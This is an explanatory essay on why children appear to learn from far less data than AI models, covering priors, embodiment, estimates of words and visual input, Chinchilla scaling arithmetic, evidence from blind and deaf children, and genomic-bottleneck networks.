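# Embodied Learning and Real-World Experimentation in Humans and Machines

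## What sample efficiency, priors and embodiment mean

Sample efficiency measures how little data or interaction a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Machine-learning researchers use it to compare algorithms, and both they and developmental psychologists use it to compare algorithms with people. People are usually much more sample-efficient. For example, children learn words and teenagers learn to drive from far less recorded data than AI systems use for the same tasks. Researchers disagree about why. Possible explanations include evolution, the years of experience that precede any particular lesson, having a body, and a better learning algorithm in the brain.

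The psychologist Claire Stevenson gives a version of a common example in van der Maas and Stevenson's magazine exchange *Ask the Expert* (2022). A toddler's training data on zebras consist of one drawing in her only picture book. When she first sees a live zebra at the zoo, she recognizes it at once, even though it may be facing another way or half hidden by a tree.

Stevenson's explanation is that the girl already knew about horses, both drawn and alive. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), similarly argues that a child has already divided the world into objects, animals and actions, so she only has to attach a new word to an existing category. Children also have to learn to apply what they see in pictures to real things. Strouse, Nyhout and Ganea (2018), in *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information*,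 review evidence that two-year-olds who can name the things in a picture of a room still struggle to use that picture to find an object hidden in the real room. Infants transfer words to real objects most easily from photographs and least easily from cartoons. When Khu, Graham and Ganea (2014), in *Learning from picture books*, used a book to show infants how to work an unfamiliar object, 21-month-olds were more likely than 18-month-olds to try the same action on the real one. So the girl might well have responded differently at the zoo if she had been a year younger or had seen a more cartoonish picture of a zebra.

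### Why a ratio needs a task, a score and a starting point

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), describes sample efficiency as how much data a learner must see in a domain before it can operate there fluently and competently. Measuring it takes more than this description. Suppose two programs learn to say whether a photograph shows a zebra, a task on which guessing scores 50%. Program A starts from random settings. Program B has already been trained on a million photographs of other animals. The numbers are invented.

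| Photographs from the zebra task | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | 55% | 85% |
| 100 | 65% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 96% | 96% |

With a pass mark of 80%, B needs one photograph and A needs 1,000, so B looks a thousand times as efficient. The ratio drops to a hundred at 90%, and at 96% A and B need the same number of photographs.

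If we count the million earlier photographs, B needs about a thousand times as many photographs as A to reach 80%. Whether we should count them depends on what B does next. If both programs must learn a thousand new animals to 90%, and A starts afresh each time, A uses 10 million photographs and B uses 1.1 million, including the earlier million. Training on a large initial set can therefore reduce the total data a learner needs when it has many tasks ahead of it.

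The dispute over driving lessons is largely about how to count what people learn before their first lesson. The LessWrong post argues that people do not learn to drive in thirty hours, because roughly two decades of other learning come first. Patel replies to this kind of argument that the gap between people and machines stays very large even with a teenager's earlier life included. In the comments under the post, Steven Byrnes, whose views it discusses, objected instead that no existing general-purpose algorithm could become a human-level driver after eighteen years of varied experience and then thirty hours at the wheel. The post's author guessed, at about 60%, that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could reach that level with about two years of varied real driving. Neither of them pointed to an experiment that would settle the question, but Byrnes's version at least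 gives the person and the algorithm the same starting point.

A sample-efficiency ratio also doesn't show how each learner reached its score. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) raises the possibility that people and machines with radically different sample efficiencies reach the same score through very different stages, rather than the same stages at different speeds.

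### Three timescales of learning

Animals learn at several speeds at once. In *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, Wang (2020) describes nested loops in which slow learning makes faster learning possible. Over generations, evolution builds in what applies almost everywhere, such as basic movements and perhaps core knowledge (the proposal that infants start with basic systems for objects, agents, number and space). Over a lifetime, an animal learns how kinds of tasks work, such as finding its way around cities. Within a single task, it adapts to particulars, such as where a restaurant is in a new city.

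An early experiment with monkeys shows how slow learning across many tasks can make learning within each task fast. The experimenters gave each monkey a new pair of objects every six trials, and only one object in each pair earned a reward, regardless of its position. The best policy is to guess on the first trial, then stay with that object if it was rewarded and switch if it was not. This gets an average of 5.5 trials out of 6 right, because only the first is a guess. Wang reports that the monkeys did reach this policy, but only after long training on many pairs. By then they could learn a new pair in one trial, which would have looked remarkably efficient to anyone who had not seen the earlier training.

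A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture is the fixed plan for how those numbers combine. Pretraining is training a network on a large, general dataset before it is applied to a particular task. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset from the task itself, which changes the weights again. In-context learning is when a model adapts its output to examples or instructions that the user puts in its input, without any change to its weights.

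| Timescale | In animals | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Body plan, brain layout, drives, perhaps core knowledge | Design of the architecture and the training objective |
| Lifetime | Language, everyday physics, general skills | Pretraining |
| Single task | A new word, a new game, a new city | Fine-tuning or in-context learning |

The rows do not line up well, and researchers disagree about which row pretraining belongs in. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) puts it in the top row, with evolution supplying the equivalent of pretraining on a larger data set, and *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) makes the same comparison. Patel thinks the genome is too small to hold anything like a model's trained weights, and that evolution more likely found good settings and objectives for learning. Rhodri Cusack and his colleagues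 put pretraining in infancy. They propose that babies spend their helpless months absorbing general patterns that later make specific learning quick, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Babies use ‘helpless’ infant period to learn powerful foundation models*.

Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025) replied to that last proposal in *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents*, whose title states their objection. Engineers usually pretrain a model on whatever data they have collected. A baby decides what to look at and for how long, as the psychologist Laura Schulz points out in *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (2025), an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. In the same article, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas adds that whatever evolution gave infants has very little to do with language, whereas language models start from text produced by mature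 human minds.

The lines between the rows are also partly conventional. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) puts it this way: "One level's innateness is another level's learning". *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) calls the boundaries between timescales somewhat arbitrary in the abstract, but warns that they matter in practice, because today's language models generalise differently from what they learn in context and what they learn in their weights. Retention differs too. The toddler still knows what a zebra is a week later, whereas a model that learned a word in context loses it when the context goes, unless something stores the word and supplies it again.

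### Inductive bias, and why every learner needs one

The slower loops help the faster ones by narrowing the conclusions that a learner will draw from few data. A small example shows why something has to. Suppose three exact measurements give y = 1, 2 and 3 at x = 1, 2 and 3. One learner considers only straight lines, settles on y = x, and predicts 4 at x = 4. Another prefers a certain family of curves and settles on

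y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

The extra term is zero at all three measured points, so this curve fits them exactly as well as the line does. At x = 4, the curve predicts 10. Multiplying the extra term by any number c keeps the fit perfect but changes this prediction to 4 + 6c, which can be any number.

The three measurements are consistent with each of these predictions, so the choice between them must come from the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it favour some generalisations over others that fit the same data. "Bias" is not a criticism here. Griffiths gives the standard machine-learning definition, anything other than the data that influences the conclusion, and contrasts a robot that learns to move its joints by trial and error with a newborn gazelle, which runs shortly after birth with almost no data.

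To generalize from what it has seen, a learner needs a prior that favors some possibilities over others. Suppose a learner must answer yes or no for each of ten animals and already has five of the answers. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to fill in the rest, and any one of the remaining animals gets a yes in 16 of them and a no in the other 16. A learner that gives every possibility equal weight is therefore at fifty-fifty on that animal, and it would still be at fifty-fifty if it had the other nine answers. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* claims that even simple tasks take enormous amounts of data if the learner starts with no preferences among a vast number of hypotheses. This is too mild for the ten-animal case, where no amount of data about other animals would help, and a commenter under the post made much the same correction.

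A prior is what a learner assumes about a task before it sees any data from it, whether it inherited the assumption or learned it earlier. In Bayesian statistics, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the data. If the straight line starts as a 99 to 1 favourite over the curve, the three measurements leave those odds unchanged, since both hypotheses predicted them perfectly. A fourth measurement of 10 would rule out the line. Strong priors reduce the amount of data a learner needs when they are roughly right and increase it when they are wrong.

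For the toddler, "zebra" could have meant that page, anything striped, or any animal of that shape. Children tend to extend a new noun by shape, which psychologists call the shape bias, and this immediately rules out most of the wrong meanings. DeepMind's *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks using Cognitive Psychology* reports that two image networks also matched new objects by shape rather than colour, and that the preference emerged gradually during early training, which means the networks' bias came from data.

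Whether children or a neural network are more sample-efficient can depend on the feature being learned. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught the same invented categories, with names such as "modi", to 24 children aged five to seven and to a small image network, apparently one without pretraining. Size, shape or surface pattern defined each category. Each learner saw six pairs of pictures, with labels on one, three or all six pairs, and then classified new pictures. With one labelled pair, and pictures that made the relevant feature easy to isolate, the children scored 100% on shape and 69% on size, while the network scored 53% on shape, close to guessing, and 91% on size. The comparison was not quite even, because the network went through its material 200 times and received a same-or-different signal for the unlabelled pairs, where the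 children heard only "Look at these!" These differences make the network's lead on size weak evidence of greater sample efficiency, but they less easily explain why the children did better on shape and the network on size.

### What a body might add

Embodiment means having a body whose senses and movements determine what data the learner receives. People who argue that AI needs a body can be making different claims, and evidence for one claim often doesn't support another.

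Some people use "embodiment" to mean more, and more varied, sensory data. A child hears "zebra" while seeing, touching and smelling things, while a text-only model gets just the word. In principle, recordings could supply much of this data. Patel objects that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, which suggests that general intelligence doesn't depend on the sheer volume of sensation. This is a good objection to the claim about volume, but it doesn't rule out the other advantages of having a body, because a blind child still reaches for things and moves about.

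Others use "embodiment" to mean control over what data the learner receives. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, define embodied AI by agents that act on their environment and learn from the reaction, rather than passively observing. They even count an intelligent network router, which senses traffic, redirects it and adapts. On this reading, a learner doesn't need limbs, but it must be able to influence what it observes, for example by turning an object round or by changing one variable to see what happens. Changing a variable itself can help the learner separate causes from coincidences.

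The remaining sense is physical skill, such as the ability to pour a drink or fold a shirt. A robot may be good at this after training on recordings of people's movements, even if it had little control over which data it received. A program that designs experiments and sends them to a laboratory may have a lot of control over its data but no dexterity. People have all three advantages, so it is hard to tell which of them helps.

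The standard method for learning from one's own actions is reinforcement learning. At each step an agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It adjusts its policy, the rule that links situations to actions, to increase the total reward it can expect over time. The agent isn't told the right action, and a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, so the method can need a lot of practice. Sample efficiency here usually means learning from few steps of interaction. The agent must also decide when to explore. Suppose one lever always pays 5, and an untried one always pays either 9 or 1, with equal chances. With one turn left, both are worth 5 on average. With ten turns left, the known lever brings 50. Trying the other first brings 90 if it is good and 46 if it is bad (1, then nine turns back on the known lever), an average of 68. Information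 is worth more to a learner with more turns ahead, so exploration suits the young, as Griffiths notes.

It is still unclear whether AI systems can learn as much as people do from little data when both have the same task, scoring and starting point. It is also unclear whether physical interaction, including experiments a system chooses for itself, helps AI do science.

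## How much data people and machines learn from

A twelve-year-old has heard roughly 100 million words. Developers train large language models on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most claims that people learn more efficiently than machines start from this comparison, but it covers only language. Children also see, touch and hear things, and people who try to count this sensory input as well disagree about whether the child or the model receives more data.

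### Counting words

The 100-million-word figure comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. The organisers took an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, multiplied it by twelve to get 24 to 84 million, and rounded up (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*).

The yearly estimate comes from a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues. They used LENA, a small recorder that a child wears all day, with software that estimates how many words adults say nearby. According to *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year*, the count includes adult speech from within about ten feet, including speech to other people, and the software agreed with human transcribers on 82% of adult speech. *Home-literacy environments and language development in toddlers with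 Down syndrome* notes that the norms come from twelve-hour recordings of children aged 2 to 48 months. The figure for a twelve-year-old therefore assumes that children keep hearing words at about the same rate for another eight years. It also leaves out what the child reads and what other children say.

The number of words children hear varies widely between families. *Growing Up in a Digital World* reports recordings of 84 two-year-olds, who heard an average of 17,267 adult words a day, ranging from 4,228 to 34,418. Over twelve years, a child would hear 76 million words at the average rate, 19 million at the lowest and 151 million at the highest, though few children are likely to hear so few or so many words every day.

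In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. That is 32,000 words in a sixteen-hour waking day, near the top of the range for the two-year-olds, but it includes reading. He also counts each word as one token, but English text usually has about four tokens for every three words. None of these choices changes the total by more than a factor of two or three.

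The LessWrong post lists recent open models that trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. If 100 million words are about 130 million tokens, these models trained on roughly 100,000 to 300,000 times as much language as a twelve-year-old has encountered. Patel puts the gap at "close to a million fold", which is right only at the top of his range of tens to hundreds of trillions. Warstadt and colleagues give a smaller ratio, 1,000 to 10,000, because they were considering earlier models. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* calculates that to reach even a trillion words, a baby would have to hear 200 million words a day, twice the twelve-year-old's lifetime total, for thirteen years.

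This ratio compares the amount of data the child and the model received. It would also compare their sample efficiency only if they had learned the same things. The model has learned some tax law, organic chemistry and several programming languages from its trillions of tokens. The child can do many things the model can't, and most of them didn't come from words.

### Counting what a child sees

The AI researcher Yann LeCun used a simple calculation, in slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, to argue that young children receive far more data than language models do. The two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres. He assumed that each carries 10 bytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours:

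2,000,000 × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child's total is 1.15 petabytes. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, takes up 20 terabytes, so the child has received 57 times as much data. Under the same assumptions, a twelve-year-old would have received about 170 times as much as the corpus contains.

The LessWrong post corrects three of these numbers. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 *bits* a second for each fibre in a human eye, an eighth of LeCun's rate. Both eyes see mostly the same scene, so the post counts two eyes as 1.2 times one eye. And the largest open corpora have grown to 40 trillion tokens. Over 200 million waking seconds to age twelve, the retinas then deliver

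1.2 × 10⁷ bits a second × 2 × 10⁸ seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 300 terabytes. The text takes up 80 terabytes as stored, which makes the visual stream about 4 times as large. But ordinary text is predictable, and the post estimates that a token carries only about 4 bits of information rather than the 16 bits it occupies on disk. Against that smaller total, the visual stream is about 15 times as large.

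The ratio of 15 is better because the retinal figure is also an estimate of information rather than storage. It is still probably too high, because the retinal figure includes repetition. A child who looks at the same kitchen for an hour receives nearly the same picture thousands of times. The retinal rate for people is also extrapolated from guinea pigs.

Patel counts the senses too, and gets only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, hundreds of times less than the text corpus. He doesn't show his calculation, but the difference must come mainly from counting in tokens. Models that take images cut each one into patches and turn each patch into a token. If a system sampled one picture every waking second and cut it into 256 patches, it would produce about 100 billion tokens in eighteen years. By the post's estimate, the retinas send 12 million bits a second, so each visual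 token would stand for about 47,000 bits, compared with about 4 bits for a text token.

| What is counted | Child | Text corpus | Who has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, to age 12 | about 130 million tokens | 15 to 40 trillion tokens | Model, by 100,000 to 300,000 times |
| Visual information, to age 12 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | Child, by 15 times |
| All senses as tokens, to adulthood | about 100 billion tokens | 40 trillion tokens | Model, by 400 times |

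The LessWrong post claims that a child's non-text input matches or exceeds a large text corpus even when counted in a multimodal model's tokens, but its calculation is in bits and doesn't support this. Patel's unit has a weakness too, since an engineer could multiply the total by ten by sampling more pictures a second. To choose between the units, one would have to know how much of the retinal signal a child's brain learns from, which neither count measures. Byrnes also pointed out under the post that many current models train on images as well as text, so the count for models should be larger too.

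### Children who lack a sense

Children born blind offer a way to test the sensory explanation without settling which unit to measure data in. If children learn words efficiently because their senses deliver so much data, a child who loses most of that data should learn much more slowly. Byrnes thinks more than 99% of sensory data is visual, though he said he hadn't double-checked. The post's guess is that the other senses together deliver about as much data as vision, in which case a blind child would lose about half.

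*Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* compared the early vocabularies of children with different access to sight, sound and language. Blind children were less likely than sighted children to say highly visual words, but the study found no such gap for abstract words or words about sounds, as one would expect if sight mainly helps children learn about visible things. Blind people also learn to use visual words correctly in conversation. The psychologist Thomas Cutsforth thought using these words harmed blind children's thinking because the words were not based on experience. *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* reviews later studies that weakened his view, including a word-association test on which blind and sighted children did not differ.

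In the same vocabulary study, deaf children who were learning a spoken language had a broader disadvantage. They were less likely than hearing children to say words about sounds, visual words and especially abstract words. An exploratory analysis suggested that late access to language affected words of every kind. *Do auditory brainstem implants favor the development of sensory integration* similarly attributes the cognitive differences in many deaf children to difficulty in learning language rather than to hearing loss itself, although it also describes theories that early deafness changes the brain directly. A shortage of language therefore seems to harm early vocabulary more broadly than a shortage of visual data does. This fits Patel's view that the volume of sensory data isn't what makes people intelligent. It fits less well with his suggestion that deaf people need far fewer than 200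 million language tokens, and he gives no count of the signs a deaf person sees to support that suggestion.

People sometimes extend the argument to deafblind people, but the evidence there is much weaker. *Bodily-sensory modalities are linguistic modalities* (Costain and Rose, 2026) distinguishes people who become deafblind after learning a language from those deafblind from birth or their first year. Most people in the second group never get enough access to a language to acquire it fully. Most also have some remaining sight or hearing, and multiple disabilities are the norm. They therefore aren't examples of people who did fine without a lot of sensory data. Their difficulties with language don't show that a mind needs that data either, because they also have far fewer chances to take part in conversations and activities.

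In *Cognitive potential of children and adolescents with CHARGE syndrome and deafblindness*, Skei, Skei and colleagues (2024) tested 15 young people with CHARGE, a rare genetic condition that often impairs both sight and hearing. They gave parts of a standard intelligence test in the usual way, then continued with enlarged print, signs, touch and extra time. The average score rose from 78.5 to 87.5, and the deafblind participants, who had scored lower than the others at first, roughly caught up. The researchers conclude that deafblind people have the same cognitive potential. The result does suggest that ordinary tests underrate deafblind children, but the sample was tiny, the comparison group also had CHARGE and often some sensory loss, and extra time might raise anyone's score.

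Blindness is therefore the strongest evidence against measuring learning data by simply counting bytes. It provides little evidence about the role of touch, movement and hearing, which blind children still have, or about whether learning requires some minimum of sensory experience.

### Would a larger network need less data?

Larger models generally need less data to reach a given level of performance, so people might learn efficiently because the brain is a very large network. The LessWrong post compares the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, with the parameters of Claude Mythos, one of the largest current models. It puts the brain at about 150 trillion synapses and Mythos at a rumoured 10 trillion parameters. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is fifteen times as large. Patel uses 100 trillion synapses and 5 trillion parameters, a ratio of twenty, but argues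 that size cannot explain the gap because even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data.

His argument relies on a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from its limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the five constants (E, A, B, a and b) from more than 400 trained models.

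Training takes computation roughly proportional to N × D. With a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1% larger must therefore use about 1% less data. The larger model reduces the size term by about a% of itself, and the loss of data increases the data term by about b% of itself. At the best split, which people call compute-optimal, these changes cancel:

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

The size term is then b/a times the data term. Now let N go to infinity, so that the size term disappears. To keep the same loss, the data term can grow until it equals the old sum of the two terms, which is (1 + b/a) times its old value. The data term is proportional to 1/Dᵇ, so this growth corresponds to dividing D by

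(1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With the published a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the result is about 8.5.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that those published constants were wrong. They reconstructed 245 of the original results from a chart and fitted the formula again, leaving out five outliers. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the predictions worse. The published constants also implied about 70 training tokens for each parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected fit is

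L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

which agrees with a ratio of about 20. The table gives the saving in data for several sets of constants. The last two are artificial cases from Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, who used them to test a different way of fitting such curves.

| Constants | a | b | Data saved by infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
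| Published, rounded | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Published, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Corrected | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| Artificial, equal exponents | 0.31 | 0.31 | 9.4 times |
| Artificial, very unequal exponents | 0.46 | 0.15 | 6.6 times |

Patel's claim that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result is nearly right. For any b, the saving is less than e^(1/a), which is about 19 when a is 0.34. A thousandfold saving would require a to be below about 0.145, less than half of any value in the table.

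Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the corrected formula, its limited size adds 0.081 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.075. An infinitely large model could match Chinchilla's loss with about 190 billion tokens, which is still more than a thousand times the number of words a twelve-year-old has encountered. If the brain is only fifteen times as large as a compute-optimal model, then by the same formula it would need about a quarter as much data to reach the same loss.

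### What the formula leaves out

This limit applies to a model that starts out compute-optimal, and many models don't. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers often train a small model on far more data than is compute-optimal because a small model is cheaper to run. Much of that data makes up for the model's small size. If a model is trained on a hundred times the compute-optimal amount of data for its size, or about 2,000 tokens per parameter, then by the corrected formula an infinitely large model could match it with about 180 times less data. Patel's factor of ten is much too low for a comparison with such a small model. It is more accurate for the largest models, which, according to Czech and colleagues, developers still often train near the compute-optimal point.

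The formula also describes only one family of networks, trained in one way, over a limited range. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the advice on how to divide a compute budget holds under various changes to the analysis, but this is not evidence about models with far more parameters than tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit was poor for the runs with the fewest tokens per parameter (below 0.4). A child learns from about one word for every million synapses. Even if the child's sensory data count as tokens, a brain would be far outside the range.

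Real models also behave differently from the formula when data are scarce. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's estimate for a person by adulthood. The models went over the same text several times, whereas the formula assumes fresh text. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because it fitted the peculiarities of its small training set. Larger models did better only when the researchers greatly strengthened weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. By also averaging the predictions of several models, they reached a projected loss that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to reach.

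So a better training method can save data in ways the original formula doesn't cover. This fits Patel's conclusion that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether", but it doesn't show how different that curve is. A factor of five is also small compared with the language gap.

No one knows whether a synapse is equivalent to a parameter, either. The LessWrong post cites a study that needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron, so the brain may be effectively much larger than its synapse count suggests. But much of the neuron's detailed behaviour may have no use in thinking, just as a transistor has complicated physics but works as a switch. Byrnes grants that "the brain is a huge network" is a coherent explanation of both its abilities and its efficiency, but he rejects it because brains differ from language models in many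 other ways, such as how they keep learning throughout life. If the formula holds even roughly, he is right that size is not enough, and some of the gap must come from better priors, better data or a better learning method.

### Data for each new skill

Patel argues that models still need a great deal of data after their first trillions of tokens, even if those tokens may stand in for what evolution and childhood give a person. An educated adult can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, but he says AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts for each skill to write example solutions, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. His examples include specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a common reinforcement-learning method has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands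 of times.

The LessWrong post points to in-context learning in response. A large model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, use a new programming interface after reading its documentation once, and follow the conventions of code it has just seen. On this account, the inefficiency comes from training from scratch, and a model with rich enough representations adapts about as quickly as a person.

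These replies partly address different questions. A model reading the manual for a new tool has to learn only a little beyond what it already knows, while Patel is talking about skills that a model performs unreliably even with instructions. A person who practises such a skill also gets lastingly better at it, whereas a model doesn't retain what it learned in context. In-context learning therefore shows that models can learn some new things from very few examples, but not that they can learn a profession that way.

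But Patel's evidence is about what companies buy, and companies have little reason to find the smallest amount of data that would work because, as he says, they can spread the cost of training over billions of uses. The experiments of Kim and colleagues suggest that training can use far more data than necessary. When they continued to train an existing model on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion. A fairer test of Patel's claim would give a pretrained model and an educated adult the same manual and the same few practice problems for an unfamiliar skill, then test both again a week later without the manual.

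## What evolution could have built into the brain

Almost everything that evolution passes on to a baby's brain has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. There are four possible letters at each position, so each one holds two bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) rounds this up to about a gigabyte. Patel's figure in *The data black hole at the center of AI* is 3 gigabytes, the size of a file that uses one byte for each letter of the genome. Only part of this information concerns the brain, since the same genome is also used to build the liver and skeleton.

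Zador compares the genome with the brain's wiring, assuming 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of where every connection goes would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A list of connection strengths wouldn't fit either. At 16 bits each, the whole genome could store 375 million strengths, or one for every 270,000 connections.

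A small enough animal's genome has room to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table with one bit for every possible connection between them takes about 91,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits. Zador notes that worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

The capacity argument therefore rules out a stored table of a person's connections, like the file of weights that a developer loads to run a trained model. People could still inherit a lot of skill, because a short rule can specify a large network. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size. Zador also gives the example "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", which is just as short, although finding that network would still take an enormous amount of computation.

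The genome could contain wiring rules, which determine which types of cell connect, and learning rules, which determine how experience changes those connections. It could also specify what an animal finds rewarding or painful, and when it is most ready to learn something. A chick, for example, becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees in its first days, but no longer forms this kind of attachment after that period.

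Many animals inherit detailed behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and Zador reports that young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* cites newly hatched turtles that head for the sea and mice that react defensively to a looming shape. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. An animal born with 98% of its adult abilities will usually outcompete one that starts with 50% and needs a month to catch up.

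People are a difficult case for this argument because they are helpless for so long after birth. Zador answers that inherited circuits can also be a scaffold for learning. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, they already form a map of the space, but they have to learn what is in it. He suggests that language may work similarly.

### How a small network can generate a large one

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a short set of rules could produce a network that works before it has learned anything. They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a large one. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, a rough stand-in for the molecules on a real neuron's surface. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on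 every pair sets all the large network's weights.

The researchers wanted few errors before training and a small genome, which they wrote as minimising

J = E₀(G) + γH(G).

E₀ is the large network's error before training, H is the amount of information in the genome G, and γ sets the penalty for a larger genome. In practice, the researchers fixed the size of the small network and reduced the error.

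For handwritten digits, they started the large network with random weights and trained it on 10,000 images. They then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, replaced the large network's weights with these approximations, and repeated the process. After 500 rounds, they tested the generated network on new images without training it further. Guessing would score 10% on either task in the table.

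| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score before training | Score when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | about 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

The method also worked on video games. In the shooting game BeamRider, the generated network played from the start almost as well as a trained one, even at about 3,500-fold compression.

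These results show that a small genome can encode a skill, but they are weaker evidence that it can speed up learning. On the photographs, the generated network started ahead but then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached the same score. The network for digits had no advantage on pictures of clothing, which it learned slightly more slowly than a network with random weights.

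Transfer worked better from the photographs to images of house numbers. A network with random weights needed about 20 passes through the house numbers, while one that started with the generated weights needed about one. Copying all the trained weights made learning equally fast but required 92 times as many parameters. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the generated version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes and the copied version in 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. So compression kept general information about images in the early layers, while the last layers were too specific to the original task.

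Compression also changed the gait a simulated animal learned. Uncompressed networks often made it tumble forward or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as a normal run. Networks generated at 4.9-fold compression made it run normally. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the compressed networks did badly at first but recovered much faster than the uncompressed ones, whose odd gaits no longer worked. This supports Zador's suggestion that a small genome can be an advantage, because it favours simple rules that keep working when conditions change.

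The analogy with evolution is loose, however. The small network learns directly from the trained weights, as if what a parent practised could rewrite its genes. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, but they think natural selection could have a similar effect over time. They also chose the large network's architecture themselves and didn't count it as part of the genome. Their 3,500-fold compression is far short of the 600,000-fold gap for the human brain. Much greater compression is possible in principle, because the smallest possible genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but no one has shown that a brain-sized network generated this way would be useful for any task.

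Later work has extended the method without closing that gap. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version that generates a range of possible values for each weight and performs better at high compression. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that generated networks with internal feedback performed as well on two tasks as directly trained ones, though the generated networks had much simpler weights. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) had already applied the bottleneck to the rules for changing connections, which is closer to inheriting an ability to learn.

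### Core knowledge and what infants learn early

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke developed the idea of core knowledge. On her account, infants expect an object to move as one connected whole, to follow a continuous path, and to affect other objects only by touching them.

Philip Kellman and Spelke tested the first of these expectations in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (1983). They showed four-month-olds a rod moving from side to side behind a block, with only its two ends visible. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the block and showed them either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap between them, both of which fit what the infants had seen. Infants generally look longer at novel things, so if they had taken the rod to be a single object, they should look longer at the two pieces. They did. When the rod had stayed still behind the block,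 they had no preference, so they seem to have relied on the ends moving together.

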